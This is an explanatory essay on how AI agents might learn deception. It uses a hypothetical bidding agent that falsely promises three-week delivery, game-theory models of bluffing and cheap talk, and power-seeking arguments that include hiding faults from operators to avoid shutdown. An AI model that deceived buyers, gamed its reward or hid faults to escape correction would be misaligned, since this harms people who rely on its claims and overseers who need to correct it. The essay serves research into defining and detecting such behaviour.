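# Deception as a Learned Strategy Among Humans and AI Agents

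## What is claimed, and what counts as deception

Deception as a learned strategy is misleading behaviour that an agent learns because it works, without anyone having asked for it. Suppose a manufacturer trains a software agent to bid for supply contracts and scores it by the number it wins. The factory needs five weeks to fill an order, but bids that promise five weeks win 20% of the time, while bids that promise three weeks win 50%. Each round of training makes the winning kind of bid slightly more likely, until the agent routinely promises three weeks. Buyers believe the promise and plan around a date the factory cannot meet. Nobody at the company told the agent to make false promises, and the company may not know that it does.

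Ward, Toni and Belardinelli wrote in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (2023) that capable AI agents may learn to deceive once they act alongside others, because deception is "an effective strategy for achieving a wide range of goals". Their 2022 paper, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, contains almost the same sentence. Both papers use the claim to explain why a careful definition of deception is worth having, and neither tests it. For support, the 2023 paper cites a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues on systems that might perform well in training in order to pursue different goals once in use, and an essay by Heather Roff, then a senior research analyst at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

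Roff's essay *AI Deception*, published in IEEE Spectrum, was part of a project of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's notice of the essay, also titled *AI Deception*, is dated 24 February 2020, though Ward and his co-authors cite the essay as 2021. Most writing on AI and deception at the time dealt with people fooling machines, for instance with doctored stop signs that a self-driving car reads as speed limits. Some dealt with people using machines to fool other people, as with faked video. Roff asked what happens when an agent learns to deceive without any human intending it. She conjectured that robot swarms might learn to mislead enemy sensors, or that a badly specified tax assistant might leave income off a return so that its user owes less. She held that agents can learn such behaviour under the right conditions, but the works she cited there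 were a book on trickery in war, a taxonomy of robot deception, a paper on white lies and a paper on designing deceptions to protect information systems. The essay framed the question well but offered little evidence to answer it.

### The basic terms

An agent is a person or system that chooses actions to pursue a goal. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) repeats a more precise test from earlier work, under which an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects on the world. A printed price list fails this test, but the bidding program passes because training would have steered it away from three-week promises if those promises had lost contracts. A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that acts through messages, choices or software tools.

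An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. "Promise three weeks to every new buyer" is a policy, and so is "promise three weeks only when a rival is bidding". Training repeatedly adjusts the policy to increase the reward, a number that stands in for the agent's goal. The reward can represent that goal poorly. The manufacturer presumably wants customers who come back, but the reward in the example counts only signed contracts.

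The signaller is the agent that sends a message or acts in order to be seen, and the target is the agent whose belief this affects. Seller and buyer are in a mixed-motive setting, where interests partly agree and partly conflict, because both want a deal but on different terms. This conflict gives the seller a reason to mislead the buyer, which can work only because the buyer also wants a deal and so has a reason to keep listening.

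The distinction between incentive-only and instructed deception also matters a good deal for the experiments. The bidding agent's deception is incentive-only because the agent has a reason to mislead but no instruction to do so. If the sales director had told it to promise three weeks regardless, the deception would be instructed. That would be evidence that the agent can deceive and follows orders, but little evidence of what agents learn unprompted. Psychologists face the same problem when they study people. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) warned that lies told at an experimenter's request may differ in kind from lies people tell for their own ends.

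### Four definitions and a robot butler

Roff imagines a robot butler that answers "Very nice" when its owner asks "How do I look?" If the owner's suit actually looks dreadful, whether the butler has deceived its owner depends on whose definition of deception we use.

In their 1988 work on the evolution of deception, Bond and Robinson defined it as "false communication to the benefit of the communicator". This definition requires a benefit but no intention, which suits biology, where camouflage and mimicry count as deceptive. For a program, the closest equivalent to a benefit is reward. An AI butler that falsely praises its owner's suit therefore deceives if it earns reward from the owner's approval, but not if it offers the praise purely to calm the owner's nerves. Roff notes that the definition excludes altruistic and paternalistic deception.

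Whaley's 1982 theory, which he built largely from cases in war and stage magic, requires intent but not a gain. According to the National Research Council's summary, Whaley defines deception as a misperception that one party deliberately induces in another. He calls unintentional misleading misrepresentation.

The philosopher Thomas Carson sets stricter conditions for both the deceiver and the target. In his 2010 book, deceiving means intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share. The target has to end up believing it, so if an owner sees through the compliment, it is only an attempt to deceive. Carson offers more than one wording, which James Edwin Mahon compares in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). The stricter wording requires the deceiver to believe the claim is false, while the looser one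 requires only that the deceiver not believe it is true. Mahon gives the example of a man with no opinion about a bridge who persuades a woman that it is safe, when in fact it is dangerous. The looser wording matters for AI because a language model may produce an assurance without having anything that amounts to a view on the matter. Ward and colleagues adopt this wording in their formal version.

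*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. The definition is meant to apply without settling what machines believe. An observer can learn almost nothing from a single "Very nice" about the owner's clothes. To identify deception under this definition, the observer has to collect many answers and find that they vary with what the owner approves of rather than with the clothes.

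| The butler says "Very nice" because... | Bond and Robinson | Whaley | Carson | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| praise earns it reward, though it rates the suit as poor | Yes | Yes, if pursuing reward this way counts as intent | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if it does so regularly |
| praise will calm the owner, and it gains nothing | No | Yes, given intent | Yes, given intent | Yes, if it does so regularly |
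| its camera misread the suit as a good one | Yes, if the praise happens to pay | No | No | No, unless the errors follow a pattern that serves its reward |
| it says so to everyone and never assesses clothes | Yes, if the praise pays | Only if it misleads on purpose | Given intent, yes on the looser wording and no on the stricter | Yes, if training for approval produced the habit |

Most social scientists agree with Whaley and Carson that deception is intentional. Chadwick and Stanyer (2021) reviewed thirty years of deception studies across several disciplines and found that most accounts take this view. AI researchers have tended not to require intent. *AI Deception* (November 2025), a survey, draws on research on animal signals and defines deception as systems inducing false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit themselves, which is close to Bond and Robinson's initial definition.

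The looser definitions make the evidence look stronger than it is. Park and colleagues count as deceptive both chatbots that agree with whatever the user thinks and models that repeat common misconceptions from their training text. Neither is much like the bidding agent. For example, a model that repeats the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis gains nothing if the reader believes it.

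### Saying false things and leaving things out

Roff sorts deceptive acts into commission, where an agent sends misinformation, and omission, where it withholds information or hides. The two can be hard to separate. Her tax assistant leaves items out, but the finished return then states a false total.

True statements can mislead too. If the factory once filled an order in three weeks, the bidding agent can write "we have delivered in three weeks" and let the buyer draw the wrong conclusion. Philosophers call this paltering. Carson defines deception by the belief caused rather than the sentence used, so paltering counts as deception when it succeeds in misleading someone. In *Lying and omissions*, Fallis argues that half-truths and lies of omission can be as common and as dangerous as outright lies. According to the National Research Council, however, folk morality attaches more weight to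 deception by commission than to deception by omission.

Philosophers disagree about how much silence counts as deception. Chisholm and Feehan's very broad 1977 definition included causing someone to lose a true belief, keeping someone from acquiring one, and merely allowing a false belief to stand, intended or not. Mahon thinks some of these cases are keeping someone in the dark rather than deceiving them, because having no idea what the capital of Estonia is differs from thinking it is Riga. Carson takes a middle position, where silence can be deceptive depending on what the other person expects. On his view, a tax adviser who says nothing about an exemption her client could claim has deceived the client, because the client relies on her to mention it. In his review of Carson's *Lying and Deception* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Mahon replies that a duty to speak does not show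 that the silent adviser meant to plant a false belief, since she might just be lazy.

An experimenter who checks only whether an AI agent's messages are false will miss an agent that has learned to mislead with true statements or keep quiet. But counting every silence as deception would include any negotiation where a party keeps its lowest price to itself. Ward and colleagues' 2022 paper deliberately uses a broad definition that covers omissions and even misleading side effects, because they think a high standard of truthfulness suits safety-critical uses. In one of its examples, an AI guards a diamond and is rewarded for precise predictions. It reports the diamond's position in coordinates no human can interpret, so its operator can't tell whether the diamond is still in the vault. This counts as deception under the 2022 definition but should not under the 2023 one, because the AI has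 no reason to influence an operator whose actions don't affect its reward.

### Does deception need a theory of mind?

Roff points out that most definitions of deception require intent. Intent to mislead seems to require a theory of mind, the capacity to represent what others believe, want and are likely to do, and the AI agents of 2020 had none. So either every case of AI deception is a person's deception carried out by machine, or deception does not require intent. She leans towards the second answer. Agents can learn to hide resources or send false information without understanding what deception is, although she expects far more deception from agents that do model other minds.

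There are several ways to drop the requirement without counting every accident as deception. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, draw on biology to define a deceptive state as one whose function is to cause a misinformed state in someone else. If we extend this definition to trained agents, which they do not, a habit would be deceptive if it survived training because it misled people. A forum post, *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, replaces both mental terms with quantities. "Intentionally" becomes "to the sender's benefit", and "false belief" becomes a drop in the logarithm of the probability that the target gives to the truth. If the butler's owner initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the suit looks bad, and the compliment lowers this to 10 per cent, the score falls from about −0.69 to −2.30. This graded measure captures partial deception, which a yes-or-no account of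 belief cannot. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that weakness in their own account, which infers beliefs and intentions from agents' behaviour.

Park and colleagues go further and argue that today's systems may well have beliefs and goals. They appeal to functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in a system, whether the system is made of neurons or circuits. If we can't explain what a system does without saying that it wanted to win, that is some reason to think it has that goal. They acknowledge that other philosophers also require internal representations with the right content and causal powers, and that some computer scientists regard language models as playing roles, or as predicting words without understanding. They reply that a model that takes on a deceptive role can still do harm.

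That seems right about harm, but it leaves open how to predict what an agent will do. An agent that has picked up the habit of promising three weeks will probably keep promising it even when the buyer knows better, while one that represents what the buyer believes can choose when to lie and to whom. We can't distinguish these agents by observing them in one fixed situation, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not always reveal beliefs and intentions.

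### Error, hallucination and cheating

Two of Ward and colleagues' examples show how ordinary mistakes differ from deception. In the first, a submarine honestly reports the location of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and the other submarine forms a false belief. This is not deception because the sender never intended to cause that belief. In the second, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99 per cent accurate calls a ball in when it was out. The umpire did intend the player to believe the call, but this is not deception either, because the umpire believed it too.

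A language model hallucinates, or confabulates, when it produces fluent but false statements. Park and colleagues distinguish this from learned deception because it does not involve systematically manipulating anyone. But if a model invents answers because its training rewarded the confident answers that users like, its falsehoods begin to form the kind of pattern that their definition of deception describes.

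Cheating on a task is also different from deception. If the bidding agent enters imaginary contracts in the sales database, it has gamed its reward, even if nobody looks. It deceives once a manager reads the database and believes the figures, at least if producing that belief was part of how the trick worked. Cheating and deception coincide when the cheating works by creating a false appearance. For example, Park and colleagues describe digital organisms that learned to play dead so that a test designed to weed out fast replicators would pass over them.

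### What the evidence would have to show

The sentence from 2023 combines several claims that could be true or false independently. One assumption is that deception helps agents achieve many kinds of goals. In the opening example, deception earns much more than honesty, but only because the reward ignores late delivery. Suppose each late delivery carries a penalty c, measured in contracts. Overstating then earns 0.5 × (1 − c) per bid, compared with 0.2 for honesty, so it does better only while c is below 0.6. To judge how often deception does better in real settings, we need game theory and the record of human conflict and trade.

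The claim is also about learning. Even when a lie would benefit an agent, the agent won't learn to tell it if training never leads the agent to try it, or if another part of training suppresses it first. Only experiments with agents that learn can settle whether they learn such lies, and these experiments are most informative when incentives alone produce the deception.

An experiment with naive or unchanging targets cannot show whether deception lasts once the targets adapt. Game theorists call a set of policies an equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, and a lie that works against trusting buyers may not be part of any equilibrium. If every bidder promises delivery in three weeks, the promise carries no information, buyers learn to ignore it, and the overstated bid loses its advantage. The honest bidder is not much better off, however, because buyers no longer believe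 true delivery dates either.

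## Game theory: when misleading another agent pays

A seller gains nothing from a false promise if every buyer ignores it, but buyers usually do worse if they ignore everything a seller tells them. Game theorists can calculate how much misleading behaviour survives when the target knows the signaller's motives and responds as well as it can. The amount depends mostly on how often the signal is true and how far the two sides' interests conflict.

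### A weak army that stands its ground

Ward and colleagues build their definition of deception around a war game. The signaller commands an army that is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target earns 1 if it attacks a weak army or spares a strong one, and nothing otherwise. The signaller earns 2 if the target spares it, plus 1 for defending with a strong army or retreating with a weak one.

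Suppose the signaller is honest, defending when its army is strong and retreating when it is weak. The target's best reply is to attack if the signaller retreats and spare it if it defends. A weak signaller that retreats is therefore attacked and earns only 1. If it defended, the target would think it was strong and spare it, and it would earn 2 instead, so honesty is not an equilibrium.

If the signaller always defends, whether its army is strong or weak, and the target attacks only armies that retreat, neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. Nine in ten defenders are strong, so the target earns 0.9 on average by sparing them and would earn 0.1 by attacking them. A weak signaller earns 2 by defending and would earn 1 by retreating, while a strong one earns 3 by defending and would earn nothing by retreating. The target tolerates the bluff even if it knows the signaller's policy,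 because calling the bluff would mean attacking nine strong armies for every weak one.

(The game has another equilibrium, in which both types retreat because the target attacks anyone who defends. It is hard to take seriously. The target would have to treat a defender as probably weak, when only a strong army could gain by defending.)

If the chance that the army is strong were lowered to 0.2 and every army defended, four in five defenders would be weak. The target would attack them all, so weak armies would go back to retreating. But if no weak army defended, the target would trust every defender, and weak armies would start bluffing again. In the only stable outcome, each side randomises at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing.

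The target is indifferent between attacking and sparing a defender only if half of all defenders are weak. Strong armies always defend and make up 0.2 of all armies, so weak defenders must make up another 0.2. Since 0.8 of armies are weak, a weak army must defend a quarter of the time. A weak army is indifferent between defending and retreating only if defending also earns it 1. If the target attacks a share *a* of defenders, defending earns a weak army 2(1 − *a*), which equals 1 when *a* is one half.

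| Average earnings | If signallers were honest | Equilibrium with 90% strong | Equilibrium with 20% strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak signaller | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Strong signaller | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Target | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

When more than half of all armies are strong, weak ones gain by bluffing and the target loses. When fewer than half are strong, weak armies earn only what they would have earned by being honest, and their bluffing hurts the strong armies, which the target no longer trusts. The target does no better than if it had attacked every army regardless of its behavior. Weak armies still can't agree to stop bluffing, because each would gain by defending once the target trusted defenders again.

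Occasional lies can survive in advice for the same reason. In a second game, from *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the signaller knows which of three numbers is correct and the target has to bet on one. The signaller usually earns more if the target bets correctly, but a tenth of the time it earns more if the target picks the next number along. Even if the signaller lies every time this happens, its advice is right 90 per cent of the time. A guess would be right only a third of the time, so the target should keep following the advice.

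The researchers also trained a simple learning agent as the signaller in both games, and it learned the deceptive policy when nothing prevented it. When they trained it on the war game as though its move could not affect the target's move, it learned to retreat when weak. They point out that the best policies in such small games are easy to work out without training. The result confirms that trial and error can find a bluff that benefits the signaller, but because the target's policy was fixed, it is little guide to learning against a target that adapts.

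### Reading belief and intention from behaviour

Ward and colleagues use the war game to define deception without looking inside the agents. On their definition, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim was true and would have acted differently had it known the claim was false. When 90 per cent of armies are strong, the target never attacks, which is what it would do if it knew the army was strong, but it would attack if it knew the army was weak. It therefore believes the army is strong, and that belief is false one time in ten. The second condition is needed because a target with no ammunition would also never attack, and we couldn't infer from this that it believed anything about the army.

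An agent intends to influence something if that influence was its reason for acting. We can test this by asking whether it would have acted differently if the effect had been guaranteed anyway. If the target were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would retreat, because it would earn 3 by retreating and only 2 by defending. So when it defends, its reason must be to prevent the attack.

Deception then has three conditions: the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes something false, and the signaller does not believe it. The weak army can observe its own weakness, but it would defend whether weak or strong. Because its behaviour doesn't depend on its strength, under the paper's definition of belief it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak. It therefore meets the third condition. If the definition of deception had required the signaller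 to believe that the claim was false, the paper's central example would not have counted as deception.

The three conditions exclude honest mistakes. The submarine's garbled message fails the first, and the umpire's wrong call fails the third.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that treating belief as all or nothing is a weakness. The problem appears when only 20 per cent of armies are strong. The target then thinks a defender is equally likely to be weak or strong, and attacks half of them. If we apply the definition round by round, the target believes the army is strong when it happens to hold off but not when it happens to attack, although it has the same information each time.

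*Lying and Deception in Games*, by the economist Joel Sobel (2019), defines deception differently, in a way that handles partial belief better. Under this definition, a signal is deceptive if the sender could have sent another that would have left the target's beliefs closer to the truth. A weak army that defends is therefore deceptive whatever the target does next, because retreating would have revealed its weakness.

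*Maybe Lying Can't Exist* measures deception by comparing what the target believes after the signal with what it believed before. When 90 per cent of armies are strong and every army defends, including the weak ones, the target remains 90 per cent confident that the army is strong, so the measure registers no deception. When 20 per cent are strong, seeing a weak army defend lowers the target's confidence that it is weak from 80 to 50 per cent. The measure would therefore detect deception only in the second case, where bluffing earns no more than honesty, and miss it in the first, where bluffing pays. Sobel considers using prior beliefs as the baseline but rejects the idea.

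### How often to bluff

Poker players face a problem like the weak army's, and the size of the bet determines how often they should bluff. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, analyse a final betting round in which one player knows whether his hand wins and the other knows only the odds. The informed player can bet or check, which means showing the cards without betting. If he bets, his opponent can fold and give up the pot, or match the bet to see the cards.

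Let the pot be P and the bet B. An opponent who calls risks B to win P + B. If a share *x* of all bets are bluffs, calling breaks even when *x*(P + B) = (1 − *x*)B, which gives

*x* = B / (P + 2B).

The bluffer in turn risks B to win P. If the opponent calls a share *y* of bets, bluffing breaks even when (1 − *y*)P = *y*B, which gives

*y* = P / (P + B).

If the pot is $100 and a player bets $100, a third of the player's bets should be bluffs and the opponent should call half the time. A call then wins $200 one time in three and loses $100 two times in three, for an average of zero. A bluff wins $100 half the time and loses $100 the other half, so it also averages zero.

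Bluffs that only break even still raise a player's profit, because they make his opponent call more of his winning bets. Suppose the player has a winning hand a quarter of the time. If he bets only with winners, his opponent can fold to every bet, and he collects the $100 pot a quarter of the time, or $25 on average. If he also bets with one in six of his losing hands, a third of his bets are bluffs and his opponent has to call half of them. His winning hands now bring in $150 on average, and his overall average rises to $37.50. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives the same one-in-six rate for this case.

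Bluffing hurts a strong army, which wants the target to believe it is strong, but helps a poker player with a winning hand, who wants the opponent to have doubts and pay to see the cards. The two games behave alike when strength is common. With a pot-sized bet, once more than two thirds of hands are winners, the player should bet every hand and the opponent should always fold.

A player who bluffs must also choose which hands to bluff with. In John von Neumann's poker model, each player gets a number between 0 and 1, and the higher number wins. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, show that when the bet equals the pot, the first player should bet with anything above 7/9 or below 1/9 and check in between. Bluffing with the worst hands makes sense because a middling hand might win if both players show their cards without betting. A third of all bets are bluffs.

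When bets are smaller, a smaller share of them should be bluffs. A column in Card Player, a poker magazine, works through a bet of three quarters of the pot, where 30 per cent of bets should be bluffs. At that rate, an opponent can't exploit the bluffs by always calling, always folding or tossing a coin. Against real people, the column recommends bluffing those who fold too much and not those who call too much. The formula protects a bluffer against a good opponent, but doing better than that requires an opponent who makes mistakes.

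### When talk costs nothing

A weak army gives up its preferred action to bluff, and a poker player risks money. Many messages require no such sacrifice or risk and bind nobody, and economists call these cheap talk.

Cheap talk can be honest without any penalty for lying if interests are close enough. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of villagers who can hunt successfully only if all of them take part. Each privately knows how great a burden hunting would be for him, and for some the burden may outweigh the benefit. With no communication, nobody hunts. But if they first announce "yes" or "no" and hunt only when everyone has said yes, a villager whose burden is too great gains nothing by saying yes.

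Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked what happens when interests are close but not identical. A sender knows the state of the world and sends a message, and a receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. In the standard example, the state θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. If the receiver chooses *y*, it loses (*y* − θ)², while the sender loses (*y* − θ − *b*)². The receiver wants the action to equal θ, while the sender wants an action higher by *b*, its bias.

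Suppose a supplier knows how many parts a factory will need next month, somewhere between 0 and 100, and always wants the factory to order five more than it needs. The supplier's bias is 5 out of 100, or 1/20. The supplier can't credibly name the exact number, because if the factory believed its reports, it would add five, and if the factory subtracted five to compensate, the supplier would add ten.

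Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the supplier can reveal only which of several ranges the number falls in. The buyer orders the midpoint of that range. At the border between two ranges, the supplier must be indifferent between the two messages, or it would change its report to get an order it preferred. Since it wants *b* more than the true number, the border plus *b* must lie exactly halfway between the two midpoints, and this happens only if each range is 4*b* longer than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the lowest has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. L has to be positive, so N distinct messages are possible only if

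2N(N − 1)*b* < 1.

With *b* = 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the supplier can send at most three. In effect it says "low" for anything up to about 13 parts, "medium" from 13 to 47 and "high" above that, and the buyer orders about 7, 30 or 73. The ranges get wider as the numbers rise because the supplier wants to exaggerate. If the factory needs 10 parts, the supplier would like an order of 15, but it has no message that exaggerates by so little. Saying "low" gets an order 8 short of 15 and saying "medium" gets one 15 too large, so the supplier tells the truth.

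As the bias *b* grows, the sender can credibly use fewer distinct messages. Once *b* reaches 1/4, the sender can't credibly use even two, and the buyer learns nothing. This outcome, known as babbling, is always an equilibrium, even when interests are close, because the sender has no reason to choose words carefully for a buyer who ignores them. The particular words don't matter either. Dean remarks that the sender could use the names of football teams, provided that both sides knew what each name meant.

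The three vague messages still reduce the buyer's typical error (the root mean square) from about 29 parts to about 13. But Sobel points out that before the sender learns the state, it too would prefer the receiver to be fully informed. The buyer's orders match the factory's needs on average either way, so the supplier's ability to exaggerate doesn't increase its sales. The vagueness also makes the orders less accurate, which is worse for both of them.

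Individual buyers can still do badly. If the factory needs 14 parts, the supplier truthfully says "medium" and the buyer orders 30, which is 16 too many. If the supplier had said "low", the buyer would have ordered 7, which is only 7 too few. Sobel calls such a message damaging and shows that damaging messages can occur even in equilibria that leave the receiver better off overall.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a continuum. At the other end are models in which the receiver can verify claims, so senders can withhold information but can't lie. Real communication often falls between the two.

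### Who gets fooled

The supplier's exaggeration fails because the buyer knows about the bias and allows for it. If sellers inflate their claims by a known amount and buyers deduct it, the claims are false but nobody ends up with a false belief. Sobel calls this puffery and counts it as lying without deception. Eilat and Neeman (2023) similarly hold that we can arguably judge deception only against what the receiver expects in equilibrium, since a receiver who doesn't believe the sender can't be deceived. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* raises the same puzzle about a predator that copies its prey's mating signal. When the signal is as likely to come from a predator as from a mate, it no longer favours either possibility, so it is unclear whether it is still deceptive.

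The war game suggests that a target can be misled about particular armies and still be right on average. When 20 per cent of armies are strong, the target sees a defence 40 per cent of the time and thinks that half of those armies are strong. It sees a retreat the other 60 per cent of the time and knows that none of those armies are strong. Its average estimate is therefore 20 per cent, which is correct. Weak armies profit when they bluff and the target spares them, but bluffing cannot make the target overestimate armies in general as long as it knows how often they bluff.

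A signaller can do better if it can commit in advance. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, study senders that publicly commit to a rule for what they will reveal. Suppose a signaller in the war game commits to defending slightly less than a quarter of the time when weak. Most defenders are then strong, so the target spares them all. Weak armies earn almost 1.25 on average instead of 1, and strong ones earn 3 instead of 2. The signaller gains by bluffing a little less often, even though the target knows the rule. Without the commitment, this strategy would fail because a weak army that is sure of being spared will always defend.

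A signaller can fool a target on average only if the target is wrong about the signaller's policy. *Deceived while Rational* (Crawford, 2019) starts from the puzzle that such targets seem common. If two sides' interests are completely opposed, a message about intentions that doesn't itself affect payoffs should carry no information in any equilibrium, and the other side should ignore it. Yet people and armies fall for such messages. Crawford notes that even when interests only partly conflict, equilibrium doesn't explain why liars tend to distort the truth in the direction that would benefit them if the target believed them.

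Wang, Spezio and Camerer modelled an experiment on allegations that Wall Street analysts had inflated stock ratings to win banking business. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and reported a number to the receiver, who then chose one. The receiver did best by choosing the true number, and the sender did best if the receiver's choice exceeded it by a bias of 0, 1 or 2, depending on the treatment. When there was no bias, senders told the truth and receivers believed them. With a bias of 2, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which reports carry no information, so the receiver should choose 3 whatever the sender reports. Senders did exaggerate, but they were more honest than the theory predicts, because their reports still rose with the true number. Receivers were also more trusting than predicted, and relied on the reports more than they should have. The theory did correctly predict that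 less information would get through as the bias grew.

Crawford explains this with a model in which people think only a few steps ahead. The simplest buyer believes what the supplier says. If a factory needs 40 parts, the supplier tells this buyer 45 and gets an order for 45. A buyer who thinks one step ahead expects this and subtracts five, but a supplier who thinks one step further says 50 and again gets an order for 45. The supplier fools the buyer whenever it reasons exactly one step further. The players are rational in that they respond correctly to what they expect, but their expectations come from a rule of thumb.

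A target who expects a lie can still be misled if they reason through too few steps. Crawford's example is from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which the general Cao Cao is fleeing and must choose between an easy main road and the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming waits on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there, a true signal of where he is. Cao Cao takes the fires for a trick, chooses the Huarong Road and walks into the ambush.

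Targets can be wrong about whom they are dealing with. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) models a mix of players who follow rules of thumb and fully strategic players who know how common each kind is. Messages make no difference to the outcome if strategic players are common enough, but if they are rare, a strategic sender chooses the message that deceives the most common kind of naive receiver. In some of these cases, strategic players exploit the others without being fooled. Hypergame theory is a more general approach, which Li and colleagues mention as a natural way to model deception because it lets players disagree about what game they are in.

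These mistakes may fade with practice. Crawford remarks that with enough repetition in an unchanging setting, "even amoebas can learn to play an equilibrium", and much of his evidence for rules of thumb comes from people's first responses to a new game. But one side may get more practice than the other. A bidding agent that has negotiated with thousands of buyers may know well how they respond to a promise of three weeks, while each buyer hears that promise from the agent for the first time.

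## Why deception might serve many different goals, and how training could find it

The weak army bluffs because of its particular payoffs, and the supplier exaggerates because it wants larger orders. To show that deception helps with a wide range of goals, an argument has to work without knowing what the agent wants. It goes roughly like this:

1. How well an agent achieves its goal usually depends on what other agents do.
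2. What they do depends on what they believe.
3. An agent that can influence their beliefs can therefore influence how well it achieves its goal, whatever that goal is.
4. An agent that is free to mislead can still tell the truth whenever the truth works best. Its best policy therefore does at least as well as the best honest policy.

The last step assumes that the target responds to each message the same way in both cases. A buyer who learns that a seller is free to lie may ignore what the seller says, and the seller can then end up worse off than one who can't lie. This happened to strong armies in the war game when only 20 per cent of armies were strong.

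"At least as well" is also a weak claim, since it holds even for an agent that never has a reason to lie. Misleading the target does better than honesty only if the signaller knows something the target doesn't, their interests conflict at least sometimes, and the target responds to the signal. The gain must also outweigh what the signaller loses by sending the signal and the risk of getting caught.

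The bidding agent meets all these conditions. Buyers can't see that the factory needs five weeks, they choose partly by delivery date, and writing "three" is as easy as writing "five". The risk depends on how often the company notices. The penalty of 0.6 contracts removes the advantage of lying only if the company catches every late delivery. If it caught only one in ten, the penalty would have to be six contracts.

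Chelărescu (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, considers mixed-motive settings more open to deception than purely cooperative or purely competitive ones. This fits the conditions above, because agents with identical interests have no reason to mislead each other and agents with opposed interests have little reason to listen. (Poker is an exception because a bet changes the stakes, so the opponent can't ignore it.) Chelărescu is mainly concerned with algorithms that let agents reward one another to encourage cooperation. A hostile agent could use such rewards to teach others policies that are bad for them, which would influence them more deeply than a false message.

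### How many goals favour a lie?

A made-up example shows how different goals can give an agent a reason to mislead. A navigation assistant knows whether the motorway is clear or jammed, but the driver doesn't. The driver believes the assistant, and takes the motorway if told it is clear and the back road if told it is jammed. The assistant might want the driver to take either road in either situation, so it could have four kinds of goal.

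| The assistant's goal | Road it wants if the motorway is clear | Road it wants if the motorway is jammed | When misreporting helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the driver there quickly | Motorway | Back road | Never |
| Sell fuel at a motorway service station | Motorway | Motorway | When jammed |
| Keep the motorway quiet | Back road | Back road | When clear |
| Play as many adverts as possible on the way | Back road | Motorway | Always |

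Three of the four goals favour a false report at least some of the time. More generally, suppose there are *n* situations that only the assistant can observe, and in each one the assistant wants the road that is best for the driver with probability *a*, independently of the others. Suppose too that the assistant can always get the driver to take either road by reporting a suitable situation. The chance that assistant and driver agree everywhere is *a*ⁿ, so the chance that misreporting helps somewhere is

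1 − *a*ⁿ.

For *a* = 0.5 and *n* = 2 this is 0.75, as in the table. For *a* = 0.9 and *n* = 10 it is about 0.65, so even an assistant that agrees with the driver nine times in ten is more likely than not to have a reason to lie somewhere.

Having a reason to lie in at least one situation is a weak condition, though, since that assistant gains by lying in only one situation in ten on average. Agreement is also unlikely to be independent across situations, because an assistant built to save drivers time will agree with them in most situations for the same reason. In the extreme case, where an assistant agrees with its driver in every situation or in none, the chance that it has a reason to lie is 0.1, however many situations there are.

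The driver's trust matters even more. Suppose *a* is 0.5, each road is best half the time, and the driver knows this but doesn't know the assistant's goal. Whatever the assistant reports, each road is still equally likely to be the better one, so a rational driver ignores the reports and the assistant gains nothing by lying. An assistant that wants to save the driver time loses its influence too.

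If *a* is 0.9, the driver should keep listening, like the target who bets on one of three numbers, so an occasional lie still works. The argument is therefore more convincing for agents that are usually worth believing than for agents whose goals are unrelated to the target's.

### Does the theorem about power apply?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a result about power that looks similar. The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it by the average reward an agent could earn from its current position across many possible reward functions. In environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

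*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the reasoning with Pac-Man. Suppose Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and finish with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign values of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and death is the best outcome in only two of them, so going right is better under most ways of assigning these values. By similar reasoning, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will tend to avoid shutdown, because shutdown is a single outcome while staying on can lead to many.

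The theorem doesn't involve a second agent with beliefs. We could treat the credulous driver as part of the environment, so that a report is a move with a predictable result. "Clear" would then send the driver to the motorway and "jammed" to the back road, whichever report is true. But since each report leads to only one outcome, the theorem gives no reason to expect the false report more than the true one.

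The navigation example gets its result by comparing whole policies. With two situations, there are four possible reporting policies, and each is best for one goal in four. Only one policy is completely honest, so most goals don't favour complete honesty, but the same is true of every other policy, including always lying.

The theorem is more relevant when telling the truth would close off options. If operators would shut an agent down after learning of a fault, hiding the fault keeps more options open. But if they would probably discover the lie and shut the agent down for that, honesty keeps more options open. Whether the theorem favours deception depends on how the operators behave, which we would have to establish separately.

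Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and that they don't yet know when seeking power comes at other agents' expense. They point out that designers try to choose good rewards, so some rewards are more likely than others.

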